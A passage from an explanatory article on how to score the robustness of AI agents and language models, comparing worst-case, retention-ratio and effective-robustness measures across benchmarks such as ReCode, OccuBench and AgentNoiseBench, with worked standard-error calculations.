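If 3% of variants are invalid, meaning they change the task or make it unsolvable, the average score falls by at most three points. Under the worst-case rule, one invalid variant out of five or ten makes every model fail the whole task.

*Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) is a benchmark with 6,554 paraphrased instructions for agents built on small language models. Three annotators checked 328 of them against the originals. After a second look at the split votes, nine (2.7%) were faulty. Eight were ambiguous about which object they meant, and one had replaced "fork" with "tine". If all such paraphrases were unsolvable and spread randomly across tasks, a perfect agent scored on its worst result would get 87% with five variants per task and 76% with ten.

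The benchmark keeps the nine flagged items to test whether agents can cope with rare synonyms. This is defensible when the score is an average, but it would be a mistake with a worst-case score, because nobody could tell whether a low score came from a weak agent or a bad paraphrase.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), which covers models that grade robots' work, takes the stricter approach by filtering out doubtful paraphrases before scoring. For example, it doesn't allow "orange block" to become "amber block", since the scene might contain both colors, or "yellow block" to become "yellow brick".

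ReCode's variants were less clean than either. Wang and colleagues showed 150 pairs of original and edited prompts to five annotators each, and in 90% of pairs a majority judged that the meaning was exactly preserved. One of the paper's examples of synonym substitution asks for words "which equal at least 4 character long in a chain", where the original had "string". If one variant in ten were unsolvable, almost no problem could be solved in all 50 variants. CodeGen-16B-mono still solved 12.8% of problems, so most of the damaged prompts must have been clear enough to work from. Flawed prompts may still account for some of its 58% drop.

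### Ten instances of the same job

A related test changes the data but keeps the operation the same. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 33 types of task in ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT requests. Each type has ten instances with different records, filters and field values. The instances are not strictly perturbations, because the correct outcome changes with the data, but they are scored the same way. A task type counts only if the agent completes all ten instances.

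The agents in this table worked by typing commands into a terminal:

| Model | Average success | All ten instances | At least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 40.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.5% | 33.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 45.5% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.3% | 9.1% | 97.0% |

Sonnet is less than six points behind Opus on average, but it could handle only three of the 33 task types (9.1%) without supervision. That isn't far from the roughly 4.5% it would have handled if its failures had been random. GPT-5.4 comes out on top because it failed every instance of five types but failed far less often on the rest. With so few task types, each figure in the middle column has a standard error of up to nine points. GPT-5.4's lead over Opus could therefore easily be luck, but Sonnet's deficit is much too large to be explained that way.

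Bechard and colleagues also tested a separate set of agents that used the same software through a web browser. GPT-5.4 completed all ten instances of 15.2% of task types, compared with 48.4% for Opus. They conclude that neither interface is more consistent in general. Consistency depended more clearly on the kind of work. In the terminal, agents completed all ten instances of 69.4% of types for ordering from a catalog and 55.0% for filling in forms, but of no types in any category where the agent had to read or calculate a displayed value.

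Each instance ran once, so these scores mix the effect of new data with ordinary variation between runs. A company that wants to automate a job may not care which of the two caused a failure, but a developer who wants to fix the agent does.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark released in November, is the most prominent recent test of this kind, though it covers models answering single questions, not agents. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It excluded tools and scaffolds so that the results would reflect the model alone.

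*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results on 136 families of four questions, each made up of an original and three variations with different wording, objects or layout. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if the model was right consistently, across repeated runs and the related questions, their average was 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five got at least one right answer in every family. Among the 18 models, the difference between the share of families a model got right at least once and the share it got right consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

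Random slips could produce the fall from 97% to 86% even if small changes don't confuse the models. A model with a 97% chance of answering any question correctly would get four in a row right 89% of the time, and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. The result still shows that a 3% failure rate matters to anyone who needs a run of correct answers.

The score is also lower than it would be on a random sample of everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues selected for failures, which makes sense in a test of weak spots. They kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Errors in perceiving images accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

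### Adversaries and ordinary users

Worst-case scoring suits situations in which the person choosing the wording has a reason to make the agent fail. If one phrasing in twenty gets a shop's agent to issue a refund against its policy, customers will find that phrasing and share it, and the agent's 95% average will overstate how well it follows the policy in practice.

But the worst of five random variants is a poor estimate of what an adversary could find. ReCode deliberately leaves out attacks that use the model's own responses to search for harmful edits, because these edits take a lot of computation to find and are hard to keep natural. A high Robust Pass therefore guarantees little. An agent that fails on one wording in ten will still pass five random variants 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one wording in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 random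 variants without a failure, and even that wouldn't measure how often the agent fails when an attacker chooses the wording.

The worst case is too harsh a measure for ordinary use. Most customers aren't trying to break anything, and the share who get what they asked for is an average, ideally one that weights common wordings more than rare ones. Under the worst-case rule, failing on a mangled prompt counts as much as failing on a normal one. ReCode's annotators rated the naturalness of edited prompts at 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.92 for the originals, mostly because of typos.

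*A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* also uses a more lenient rule, under which a model has to solve only some minimum number of the variants. For the agent with a 90% success rate, requiring four out of five variants instead of all five raises the score from 59% to 92%. A single invalid variant also no longer makes every model fail the task. But the designers have to choose another threshold, and readers have to know what it was.

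The per-task worst case is most useful for deciding which jobs to give an agent, as when the airline sends agent A's four bad request types to human staff. That decision requires a list of the tasks the agent completed under every rewording, which an average can't provide. The mean over variants is better as a single measure of how the agent performs for ordinary customers. Both come from the same trials, so reporting both, along with the number of variants and trials, requires no extra trials.

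## OccuBench: the share of the clean score that survives faults

*OccuBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a *retention ratio*, which is the success rate under the worst perturbation condition divided by the clean success rate. ReCode instead uses the worst case for each task.

OccuBench came out in April 2026 and has 382 tasks from 100 professional scenarios, such as verifying a prescription, tracing contaminated food and getting a bus route back on schedule. Most of these jobs have no public test environment, so Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, simulates one. When the agent calls a tool, the model writes the reply that the pharmacy's or bus company's software would give.

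Each task runs in four conditions: clean, with explicit faults, with silent faults, and with both. Explicit faults are visible errors such as timeouts and refused connections. Silent faults are replies that look normal but are missing data. By default, a run contains two faults, each lasting two rounds, so an agent that keeps retrying can still finish.

In one task, an agent has to work out whether a 15-unit apartment building earns at least 1.20 times its debt payments. The tool for fetching unit records returned only two units, with no error message. Claude Opus 4.6 detected that 13 were missing, called the tool again, received all 15 and correctly calculated 1.19, just below the threshold. Kimi K2.5 also called the tool again, but the fault was still active. The model then extrapolated from the two units it had to the other 13 and reported 1.72, well above the threshold.

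### Nine models with failing tools

Hu and colleagues define their robustness score as

$$R=\frac{\min(p_{\text{explicit}},\;p_{\text{silent}},\;p_{\text{mixed}})}{p_{\text{clean}}}$$

where each $p$ is the success rate in that condition. They tested 15 models on the clean tasks and nine of them with faults:

| Model | Clean | Mixed | Silent | Explicit | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3% | 65.2% | 63.1% | 73.3% | 0.87 |
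| MiniMax M2.7 | 53.9% | 46.9% | 47.1% | 52.9% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 0.84 |
| GLM-5 | 62.6% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 59.4% | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 63.9% | 53.9% | 68.1% | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69.6% | 51.6% | 56.0% | 59.9% | 0.74 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.9% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 61.0% | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.4% | 52.9% | 45.0% | 62.8% | 0.70 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1% | 40.1% | 40.6% | 50.0% | 0.63 |

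GPT-5.2 and MiniMax M2.7 both had their lowest scores with mixed faults. GPT-5.2's ratio is 67.0/79.6 = 0.84 and MiniMax's is 46.9/53.9 = 0.87, so MiniMax is more robust by this measure. But GPT-5.2 completed 256 of the 382 tasks under those faults, while MiniMax completed 179. GPT-5.2 also scored higher with mixed faults than MiniMax did with working tools.

The *relative degradation* is one minus the ratio, which is 16% for GPT-5.2 and 13% for MiniMax. ReCode's Robust Drop is calculated the same way, with Robust Pass in place of the score under the worst condition. In work on reworded prompts, this kind of figure is called the performance drop rate, which *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) takes from Zhu and colleagues.

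### Points lost, share lost, tasks completed

The loss can also be stated in percentage points, as *AgentRobustBench* (2026) does for 21 models and 22 perturbations. The three measures answer different questions:

| Measure | Question | GPT-5.2 | MiniMax M2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success under faults | How many tasks does the agent complete when tools fail? | 67.0% | 46.9% |
| Absolute drop | How many extra failures per 100 tasks do faults cause? | 12.6 | 7.0 |
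| Relative drop | What share of the agent's usual successes do faults cost? | 16% | 13% |

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks a day and its staff finish whatever the agent doesn't. A day of mixed faults adds 126 tasks to the staff's workload with GPT-5.2 and 70 with MiniMax. But the staff's total that day is 330 tasks with GPT-5.2 and 531 with MiniMax. A company that already uses an agent can use the absolute drop to plan for days with faults, but the drop is a poor basis for choosing an agent.

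The choice between two models depends on their success rates with and without faults, and on how often faults occur. GPT-5.2 beats MiniMax in every condition, so it is the better choice at any fault frequency. The frequency does matter when choosing between Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax, because Kimi leads by 10.2 points on clean tasks and trails by 6.8 with mixed faults. If a share $f$ of tasks has mixed faults, Kimi completes 64.1 − 24.0$f$ percent of tasks and MiniMax completes 53.9 − 7.0$f$ percent. Kimi therefore completes more tasks as long as faults affect fewer than 60% of them. Few companies would tolerate faults more often than that, so Kimi would usually be the better choice despite having the worst ratio in the table.

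When two agents have nearly the same clean accuracy, all three measures usually agree. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, compares CogACT, which has a clean success rate of 94%, with AVA-VLA, which has 95%. Under perturbation, CogACT scored 58.3% and AVA-VLA scored 49.7%, so CogACT lost fewer points, lost a smaller share of its clean score and completed more tasks.

The argument for a ratio is strongest when clean scores differ widely. An agent that completes 10% of clean tasks can't lose more than 10 points, however fragile it is. For this reason, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) divide by the clean score in *AgentPerturb*. They altered the instructions, procedures, context or tool descriptions in two benchmarks. Ten models lost an average of 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 on Toolathlon. But the average clean scores were 70.3 and 25.0, so the relative loss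 was larger on Toolathlon, at 26.4% compared with 21.8%. Points are also hard to compare between the two benchmarks because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't.

Dividing by the clean score doesn't remove the advantage of a weak model entirely. On APEX-Agents, Kimi-K3 had the lowest clean score of the ten, 40.0, and the smallest relative loss, 2.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol lost 5.7% but still scored 80.6 under perturbation, more than twice Kimi-K3's 39.0. One possible explanation, which would apply to MiniMax too, is that a weak model's clean successes are mostly easy tasks, and easy tasks leave more room to recover from a fault. A fairer comparison would use only tasks that both models complete with working tools, which requires results for each task. (AgentNoiseBench takes another approach, predicting the score under noise from clean accuracy.)

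### The noise in a ratio

A ratio is noisier than either of the scores in it because both of them are uncertain. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For MiniMax this is about 2.6 points in both the clean and mixed conditions. If the two conditions are treated as independent, the standard error of the ratio $r$ is approximately

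$$\text{SE}(r)\approx r\sqrt{\frac{1-p_{\text{clean}}}{n\,p_{\text{clean}}}+\frac{1-p_{\text{fault}}}{n\,p_{\text{fault}}}}$$

With $n$ = 382, this gives a standard error of 0.063 for MiniMax and 0.037 for GPT-5.2. Their ratios differ by 0.03 with a standard error of 0.07, so these results can't show which model keeps more of its clean success rate. Their plain scores under mixed faults differ by 20.1 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is far too large a difference to be chance. The ratios do separate the top of the table from the bottom. Gemini's 0.87 is almost four standard errors above Kimi's 0.63.

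The ratio is less precise when clean scores are low. An agent that completed 10% of clean tasks and kept 87% of that rate under faults would have a ratio with a standard error of about 0.20. AgentPerturb's ratios are also imprecise because each clean score comes from one run of 25 tasks. If Kimi-K3 had earned full credit instead of zero on one clean task, its clean score would have been 44.0 and its relative loss 11% rather than 2.5%. The formula above is also unreliable for samples that small. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, warn that a standard interval for ratios, which rests on the same approximation, performs poorly unless the sample is large.

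Even a standard error of 0.063 may be too low for MiniMax, because OccuBench's 382 tasks come from only 100 scenarios, and an agent that misunderstands a scenario may fail several of its tasks. Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for this kind of correlation. In data from three question-answering benchmarks, the correction multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3. If all the tasks in each scenario succeeded or failed together, OccuBench would have only 100 independent results, and MiniMax's standard error would roughly double.

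Taking the minimum biases the score downward. If an agent's true success rate were the same under all three kinds of fault, and each measured rate had an independent error of 2.6 points, the lowest of the three would be about 2 points too low on average. In practice the bias should be smaller, because every condition uses the same tasks and the measured rates therefore share some of their error. But adding a fourth kind of fault could only lower an agent's score, just as extra variants lower ReCode's.

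### Comparing the same tasks

OccuBench runs the same 382 tasks in every condition, so treating the conditions as independent discards information. The difference between two conditions' scores comes only from tasks that succeed in one and fail in the other.

MiniMax completed 206 clean tasks and 179 with mixed faults. Here is one way those totals could arise, with invented counts inside the table:

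| | Succeeded with faults | Failed with faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded clean** | 159 | 47 | 206 |
| **Failed clean** | 20 | 156 | 176 |
| **Total** | 179 | 203 | 382 |

If $b$ is the number of tasks lost under faults (47) and $c$ the number gained (20), the standard error of the ratio becomes

$$\text{SE}(r)\approx r\sqrt{\frac{b+c}{N_{\text{clean}}\,N_{\text{fault}}}}$$

where $N_{\text{clean}}$ and $N_{\text{fault}}$ are the numbers of tasks completed in each condition. With these counts it is 0.037, compared with 0.063 for independent conditions. If the faults had cost MiniMax 27 tasks and gained it none, it would be 0.024, the lowest value consistent with the published totals. The lowest value for GPT-5.2 is 0.021. Even then the gap of 0.03 between the models would be no larger than its standard error, assuming that their errors are unrelated. Pairing makes each ratio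 more precise, but probably not precise enough to rank these two.

Pairing more than halved the standard error in *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026). Gupta injected errors into agents' calls to GitLab, a platform for managing code, and tested whether written recovery advice worked better than a neutral reminder. With GPT-4o mini, the advice turned a failure into a success in 2 of 216 matched pairs and a success into a failure in 20. The other 194 pairs had the same result either way. Success was therefore 8.3 points lower with the advice, with a standard error of 2.1 points when the runs are paired and 4.7 when they aren't. However, the 216 pairs are repeated runs of only nine related tasks, so neither standard error measures how well the result would carry over to other work.

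The gain is usually smaller between different language models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that pairing typically cuts the variance of a difference roughly in half, which would bring MiniMax's standard error to about 0.044. On HumanEval, Wang estimates that pairing reduces the standard error of a typical comparison from 6 points to 4, and that pairing and averaging several runs of each task reduces it to 1 or 2.

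Readers can't do the paired calculation from average scores. *Calculating unreported confidence intervals for paired data* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2011) describes the same problem in medical studies and shows how to work around it when a p-value was published. Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by publishing the four counts for each model and condition.

The counts also allow a stricter ratio, the share of clean successes that also succeed under a perturbation. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) reports this ratio for agents that act in physical environments. In the invented table it is 159/206, or 0.77, whereas the ordinary ratio is 0.87 because it also counts the 20 tasks that succeeded only with faults. But the stricter ratio doesn't separate failures caused by faults from failures that happen by chance. Agent B, which completes any task 65% of the time, would repeat only 65% of its clean successes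 even if nothing went wrong with its tools, while Agent A would repeat all of its clean successes. A second clean run would show how many successes an agent loses by chance alone. OccuBench seems to lack one, because every percentage in its fault table matches a whole number of tasks out of 382, which suggests one trial per task and condition.

### Visible and silent faults

A score based on the worst condition doesn't show which fault was worst or how the agent handled the others. Average success across the nine models was 67.5% with working tools, 62.6% with explicit faults, 53.4% with silent faults and 54.4% with a mixture of the two. Silent faults lowered the average by almost three times as many points as explicit ones. Hu and colleagues explain that an error message prompts the agent to retry, while truncated data gives no warning.

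OccuBench also calls silent faults harder than mixed ones, but the evidence is weak. The averages differ by only one point, and five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2 and MiniMax, did worst with mixed faults. For MiniMax, the difference between silent and mixed faults was a single task.

Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 have similar robustness scores (0.75 and 0.74) but different weaknesses. Opus kept 95% of its clean success rate with explicit faults, 89% with mixed faults and 75% with silent faults, while DeepSeek kept 86%, 74% and 80% respectively. A company whose tools time out but never return incomplete data would do much better with Opus, while a company whose databases silently drop records has little reason to prefer either. Opus's developers would know to work on getting the model to check that tool replies are complete.

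Gemini 3.1 Pro completed four more tasks with explicit faults than without any, a ratio of 1.01. The faults are unlikely to have helped it, and a gain that small is well within the noise. Princeton's reliability profile caps such ratios at 1. OccuBench also tested a few models with more frequent and longer faults, and ReliabilityBench develops this kind of test further.

### When the simulator makes mistakes

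All these results depend on the language model that simulates the environment. Hu and colleagues ran eight of the agents on the clean tasks with two other simulators. The agents averaged 67.9% with Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, 63.4% with Qwen 3.5 Plus and 29.3% with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 was by far the worst simulator, although it was the best agent under all three.

GPT-5.2's errors made correct work fail. In a hospital task, it invented two empty rooms, and the agent put a patient in one of them instead of the room the agent had been told to use. In another task, an urgent support ticket had to go to a database specialist, but GPT-5.2 left the only suitable person off the staff list. It also rejected a product return by applying a deadline that the task didn't include.

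Rankings were more stable between the two better simulators, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5 Plus. The same agent was ahead with both in 24 of 28 pairs, and the top three agents were the same. The exceptions were in the middle and lower ranks, and one of them undermines the comparison of Kimi and MiniMax above, because Kimi's ten-point lead on clean tasks depends on the simulator. Kimi scored 64.1% and MiniMax 53.9% with Gemini, but Kimi scored 52.4% and MiniMax 54.7% with Qwen.

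The comparison covered only the clean condition, so the effect on the retention ratios is unknown. A poor simulator could raise them. A simulator error such as a staff list with the right person missing is much like a silent fault, except that retrying may not fix it. If such errors are common in the clean condition, they lower clean accuracy and leave fewer successes that the deliberately added faults can turn into failures.

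## AgentNoiseBench: are robustness gains only accuracy gains?

An agent that completes more tasks with working tools usually also completes more with failing tools. If a new model scores ten points higher under noise than its predecessor, the whole gain may come from being better at the tasks, not from being more robust. *Effective robustness* controls for this. It is a model's success rate under noise minus the rate expected for its clean accuracy, based on results from other models.

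### Distance from the line

The metric comes from research on image classifiers. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 models that label photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They compared each model's accuracy on the usual test photos with its accuracy on others, such as ImageNetV2, a new set gathered by the original procedure. All 78 standard models did worse on ImageNetV2, but their accuracy on the usual photos almost perfectly predicted their accuracy on the new ones.

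Their example of the problem has two models. The first falls from 80% to 75% and the second from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photos, but it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5. To compare them fairly, Taori and colleagues define $\beta(x)$ as the accuracy to expect on the new photos from a model with accuracy $x$ on the old ones. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is then

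$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the old photos and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy on the new ones. Suppose $\beta$ is 68% for a model at 80% and 79% for a model at 90%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second of −3.

To find $\beta$, they fitted a line to the 78 standard models, leaving out models with special robustness training or extra data. Including those models would have hidden part of the improvement that the line was meant to reveal. Before fitting, they also converted each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Accuracies can't go above 100%, so a straight line through them can hold only over a limited range. The logit has no upper limit and stretches the top of the scale, so a rise from 90% to 95% is about as large as one from 50% to 68%. It also gave the straightest lines in practice.

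Most methods for making classifiers robust only moved them along the line. A ResNet-50 classifier trained with AugMix, which distorts the training images, got 51% of artificially corrupted images right, compared with 42% for an ordinary ResNet-50. On ImageNetV2 it was still half a point below the line. The main exception was training on far more data, but even then the best of the accurate models was only 2.1 points above the line, and one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it.

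A model can also rise above the line by losing clean accuracy. Classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points on a test with nearly identical video frames. But the ResNet-50s among them were 8.5 points less accurate on that test than a ResNet-50 without the training. Their clean accuracy had dropped so far that the line predicted an even lower score. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for the plain change in accuracy on the harder test, and count a method as useful only if both numbers are positive.

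### When models fall on a line

Effective robustness is only meaningful if the line fits well. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models, from nearest-neighbor methods to large neural networks. On several pairs of test sets, accuracy on one explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on the other. Training a model for longer, giving it more of the same data or changing its settings moved it along the same line.

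Other pairs showed no such pattern. Models with 95% accuracy on tissue slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a hospital absent from the training data. Adding random pixel noise to small photos also broke the pattern, but adding fog didn't. On wildlife photos from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet followed one line and models trained from scratch followed another. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can even make the slope negative, so that the models that do best on familiar data do worst on new data.

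The evidence on language models comes mostly from question answering. *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared over 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's score on familiar questions alone determined its score on unfamiliar ones, and training methods meant to add robustness made no significant difference. Models that answered from instructions or a few examples in the prompt were more robust than models fully retrained on the task. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) found that question-answering models built on different base language models all fell on the same line. The paper suggests this may be because the base models had learned from similar text.

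None of these studies covers an agent that calls tools for many steps. Also, most of the regular lines come from second tests made of new, unaltered data, whereas agent benchmarks use deliberately damaged versions of the old tasks.

### Noise from users and tools

*AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) adds noise to τ²-bench, to VitaBench (food delivery, in-store services and travel) and to two sets of search questions. The kinds of noise come from logs of real conversations between users and agents. Noisy users are vague, contradict themselves, add irrelevant details, drift off topic or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Noisy tools fail outright, return incomplete, false or misleading data, or bury the answer in useless text. The search questions involve no user, so they have only tool noise.

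AgentNoiseBench uses a language model to write the noise. The researchers tuned the model's prompt to do as much damage as possible to a strong reference agent, such as o3, while keeping each task solvable. They then froze the prompt and used it for every agent.

τ²-bench grades the final outcome. *AgentNoiseBench* adds a check on how the agent got there. If $v_j$ is 1 when step $j$ of a run is valid and 0 when noise has led the agent astray, and $y$ is 1 when the final outcome is correct, a run of $T$ steps earns

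$$y \times v_1 \times v_2 \times \dots \times v_T$$

An agent that acts on a false stock figure and later reaches the right result by luck gets a 0. This rule is sensible for work where someone has to trust the process, but it makes the noisy condition harder in a second way. The check applies only to mistakes caused by noise, so it can turn successes into failures in noisy runs but not in clean ones, and some of the measured loss may come from this stricter grading.

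The paper counts 24 models, but its results table has 25 rows covering 17 models from eight developers. Eight of the models appear twice, once with "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning before acting) and once without. On τ²-bench, the average success rate across the rows is 63.6% without noise, 56.5% with noisy users and 41.8% with noisy tools. Wang and colleagues explain that a model can often use its knowledge of language to repair a muddled request, but it can't guess what a database contains.

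Of the types of tool noise, outright tool failures did the most damage, while incomplete data did relatively little. OccuBench found the reverse, perhaps because its faults were brief enough for an agent to recover by retrying. A ranking of fault types from one benchmark may therefore not hold on another.

### The line for 25 agents

Wang and colleagues measure robustness as the share of the clean score that an agent loses. Their table also contains what is needed to calculate effective robustness. With $x$ as the clean success rate on τ²-bench and $\hat{y}$ as the predicted rate with tool noise, the least-squares line through the 25 rows is

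$$\hat{y} = 0.901x - 0.156$$

or a slope of about 0.90 and an intercept of about −0.16. The correlation is 0.92, so clean accuracy accounts for 84% of the variation in the noisy scores. The rest is too large to ignore. An agent typically lies about 4 points from the line, and a few lie much further away:

| Agent | Clean | Tool noise | Predicted | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 70% | 57% | 48% | +9 |
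| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, thinking | 73% | 57% | 50% | +7 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 81% | 61% | 57% | +4 |
| GLM-4.5, thinking | 70% | 49% | 48% | +1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 30% | 35% | −5 |
| Qwen3-Max, thinking | 87% | 56% | 63% | −7 |

Qwen3-Max with thinking has the highest clean score, 17 points above o3, but with noisy tools o3 scores one point higher. If o3 really was the reference agent, its result is even more impressive, because the noise was designed to hurt its performance.

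The fit can be repeated for the other noise columns:

| Tasks and noise | Correlation | Slope | Intercept | Qwen3-Max, thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tools | 0.92 | 0.90 | −0.16 | −7 | +9 |
| τ²-bench, users | 0.97 | 0.92 | −0.02 | 0 | +6 |
| VitaBench, tools | 0.91 | 0.97 | −0.08 | −3 | +6 |
| VitaBench, users | 0.94 | 0.84 | −0.01 | +2 | +3 |
| Search, tools | 0.95 | 0.72 | +0.03 | −5 | −1 |

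Clean accuracy predicts most of the noisy score in every row. Qwen3-Max is weak only under tool noise, and with difficult users it scores about as well as its clean accuracy predicts. o3 scores higher than its clean accuracy predicts on both customer-service benchmarks but not on search. Effective robustness therefore depends on the tasks and the kind of noise as well as the agent, and a single robustness score for o3 would hide these differences.

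### Moving the line

The numbers also depend on which agents define the line. Taori and colleagues could fit theirs to 78 standard models. Here there are 25 rows, many of them close relatives, and it isn't obvious which ones count as standard. These are four reasonable choices for tool noise on τ²-bench:

| Line fitted to | Qwen3-Max, thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| All 25 rows | −7 | +9 |
| The other 24 rows, without the agent in question | −9 | +10 |
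| The 14 rows without thinking | −2 | +12 |
| All 25 rows, on the logit scale | −10 | +11 |

The result for o3 hardly changes, but Qwen3-Max could be anything from slightly to severely fragile, depending on how the line is fitted. Qwen3-Max is the most accurate agent in the table, so it pulls the fitted line toward itself, and leaving it out raises the slope from 0.90 to 0.99. The 14 agents without thinking have clean scores of at most 74%, so using their line to predict the result for an agent at 87% means extending it well beyond the data. Using the logit scale doesn't resolve the uncertainty, because its fit to these rows, with a correlation of 0.90, is slightly worse than that of plain percentages.

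Chance can also make an agent look fragile, because lucky results on the clean tasks raise its predicted noisy score. The benchmark used only a quarter of τ²-bench's tasks, each run four times. Every clean airline score in the paper's appendix is a multiple of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks with four trials each, so one task accounts for about eight points of the airline score. The airline results for user noise also appear to contain an error, because all 16 agents have exactly the same score with "boundary probing" as with no noise. So many exact ties are very unlikely, and either the noise never reached the agents or someone copied the column.

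For these reasons, a gap of three or four points from this line isn't good evidence of anything, but o3's nine-point gap, which remains with every choice of line, is worth investigating.

### Why a ratio still rewards accuracy

The retention ratio, the noisy score divided by the clean score, might seem to adjust for accuracy already. It does so only if the line passes through zero. On a line with slope $b$ and intercept $a$, the ratio is

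$$\frac{\hat{y}}{x} = b + \frac{a}{x}$$

When $a$ is negative, as it is for tool noise on τ²-bench, the ratio rises with clean accuracy. The agents in this table all lie exactly on the fitted line, so none is more robust than its accuracy predicts:

| Clean accuracy | Predicted with tool noise | Retention ratio | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29.5% | 0.59 | 20.5 |
| 60% | 38.5% | 0.64 | 21.5 |
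| 70% | 47.5% | 0.68 | 22.5 |
| 80% | 56.5% | 0.71 | 23.5 |

The strongest agent looks the most robust by the retention ratio but the least robust by the number of points lost. The correlation between clean accuracy and the retention ratio is 0.53 among the 25 real rows, so dividing by clean accuracy has not removed the effect of capability.

Two agents with nearly the same ratio can therefore differ in effective robustness. Under noise, DeepSeek-V3-0324 falls from 47% to 31%, a ratio of 0.66, and GLM-4.6 without thinking falls from 74% to 48%, a ratio of 0.65. But DeepSeek is 4 points above the line and GLM is 3 points below it, because an agent as accurate as GLM-4.6 would normally keep a larger share of its accuracy. GLM-4.6 is still the better choice for a buyer, since it completes about 50% more tasks under noise. Effective robustness helps researchers work out why an agent does well,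 but it is a poor guide to which agent to use.

The direction of the bias varies. For the search questions, the intercept is close to zero and slightly positive, so the ratio is nearly flat. For OccuBench's nine models, a line through the clean and mixed-fault scores has a slope of 1.00 and an intercept of −13 points. MiniMax M2.7, which had a slightly better ratio than GPT-5.2, is 6 points above that line, while GPT-5.2 is less than 1 point above it. The nine models lie about 6 points from the line on average, so MiniMax's position is not unusual and is only weak evidence of real robustness.

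### Reasoning ability and robustness

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not strongly correlated. This is compatible with the correlation of 0.92, which is between two success rates and means that agents with high clean scores also tend to have high noisy scores. Wang and colleagues instead compare thinking and non-thinking models by the share of the clean score lost to noise. An agent can have a high noisy score and still lose a large share of its clean score, as Qwen3-Max with thinking does.

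Effective robustness can't test AgentNoiseBench's claim in general. Least-squares fitting makes the correlation between clean accuracy and distance from the fitted line exactly zero across the models used to fit the line.

Averaged over the eight models that appear in both modes, turning thinking on raised the clean τ²-bench score and the tool-noise score by 7.5 points each. The line predicts a tool-noise gain of 6.8 points, so on average thinking moved these models almost exactly along the line, much as most robustness methods did for image classifiers.

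The average combines very different gains. Qwen3-Max gained 30 points on clean tasks and 22 under noise. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 2 and 9, and GLM-4.6 gained 1 and 8. Wang and colleagues report that thinking models tend to mistake noise for a meaningful clue and build a seemingly logical argument on it, which they attribute to training data that contained no noise. This account may fit Qwen3-Max, but it doesn't fit the other two, which gained more under noise than on clean tasks.

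AgentNoiseBench's finding that thinking models are usually less robust also doesn't hold for tool noise on τ²-bench. The models in the 11 rows with thinking kept 69% of their clean score on average, compared with 62% in the 14 rows without. Part of that difference arises because the ratio favors more accurate models, and the thinking models were more accurate.

### Training on noise

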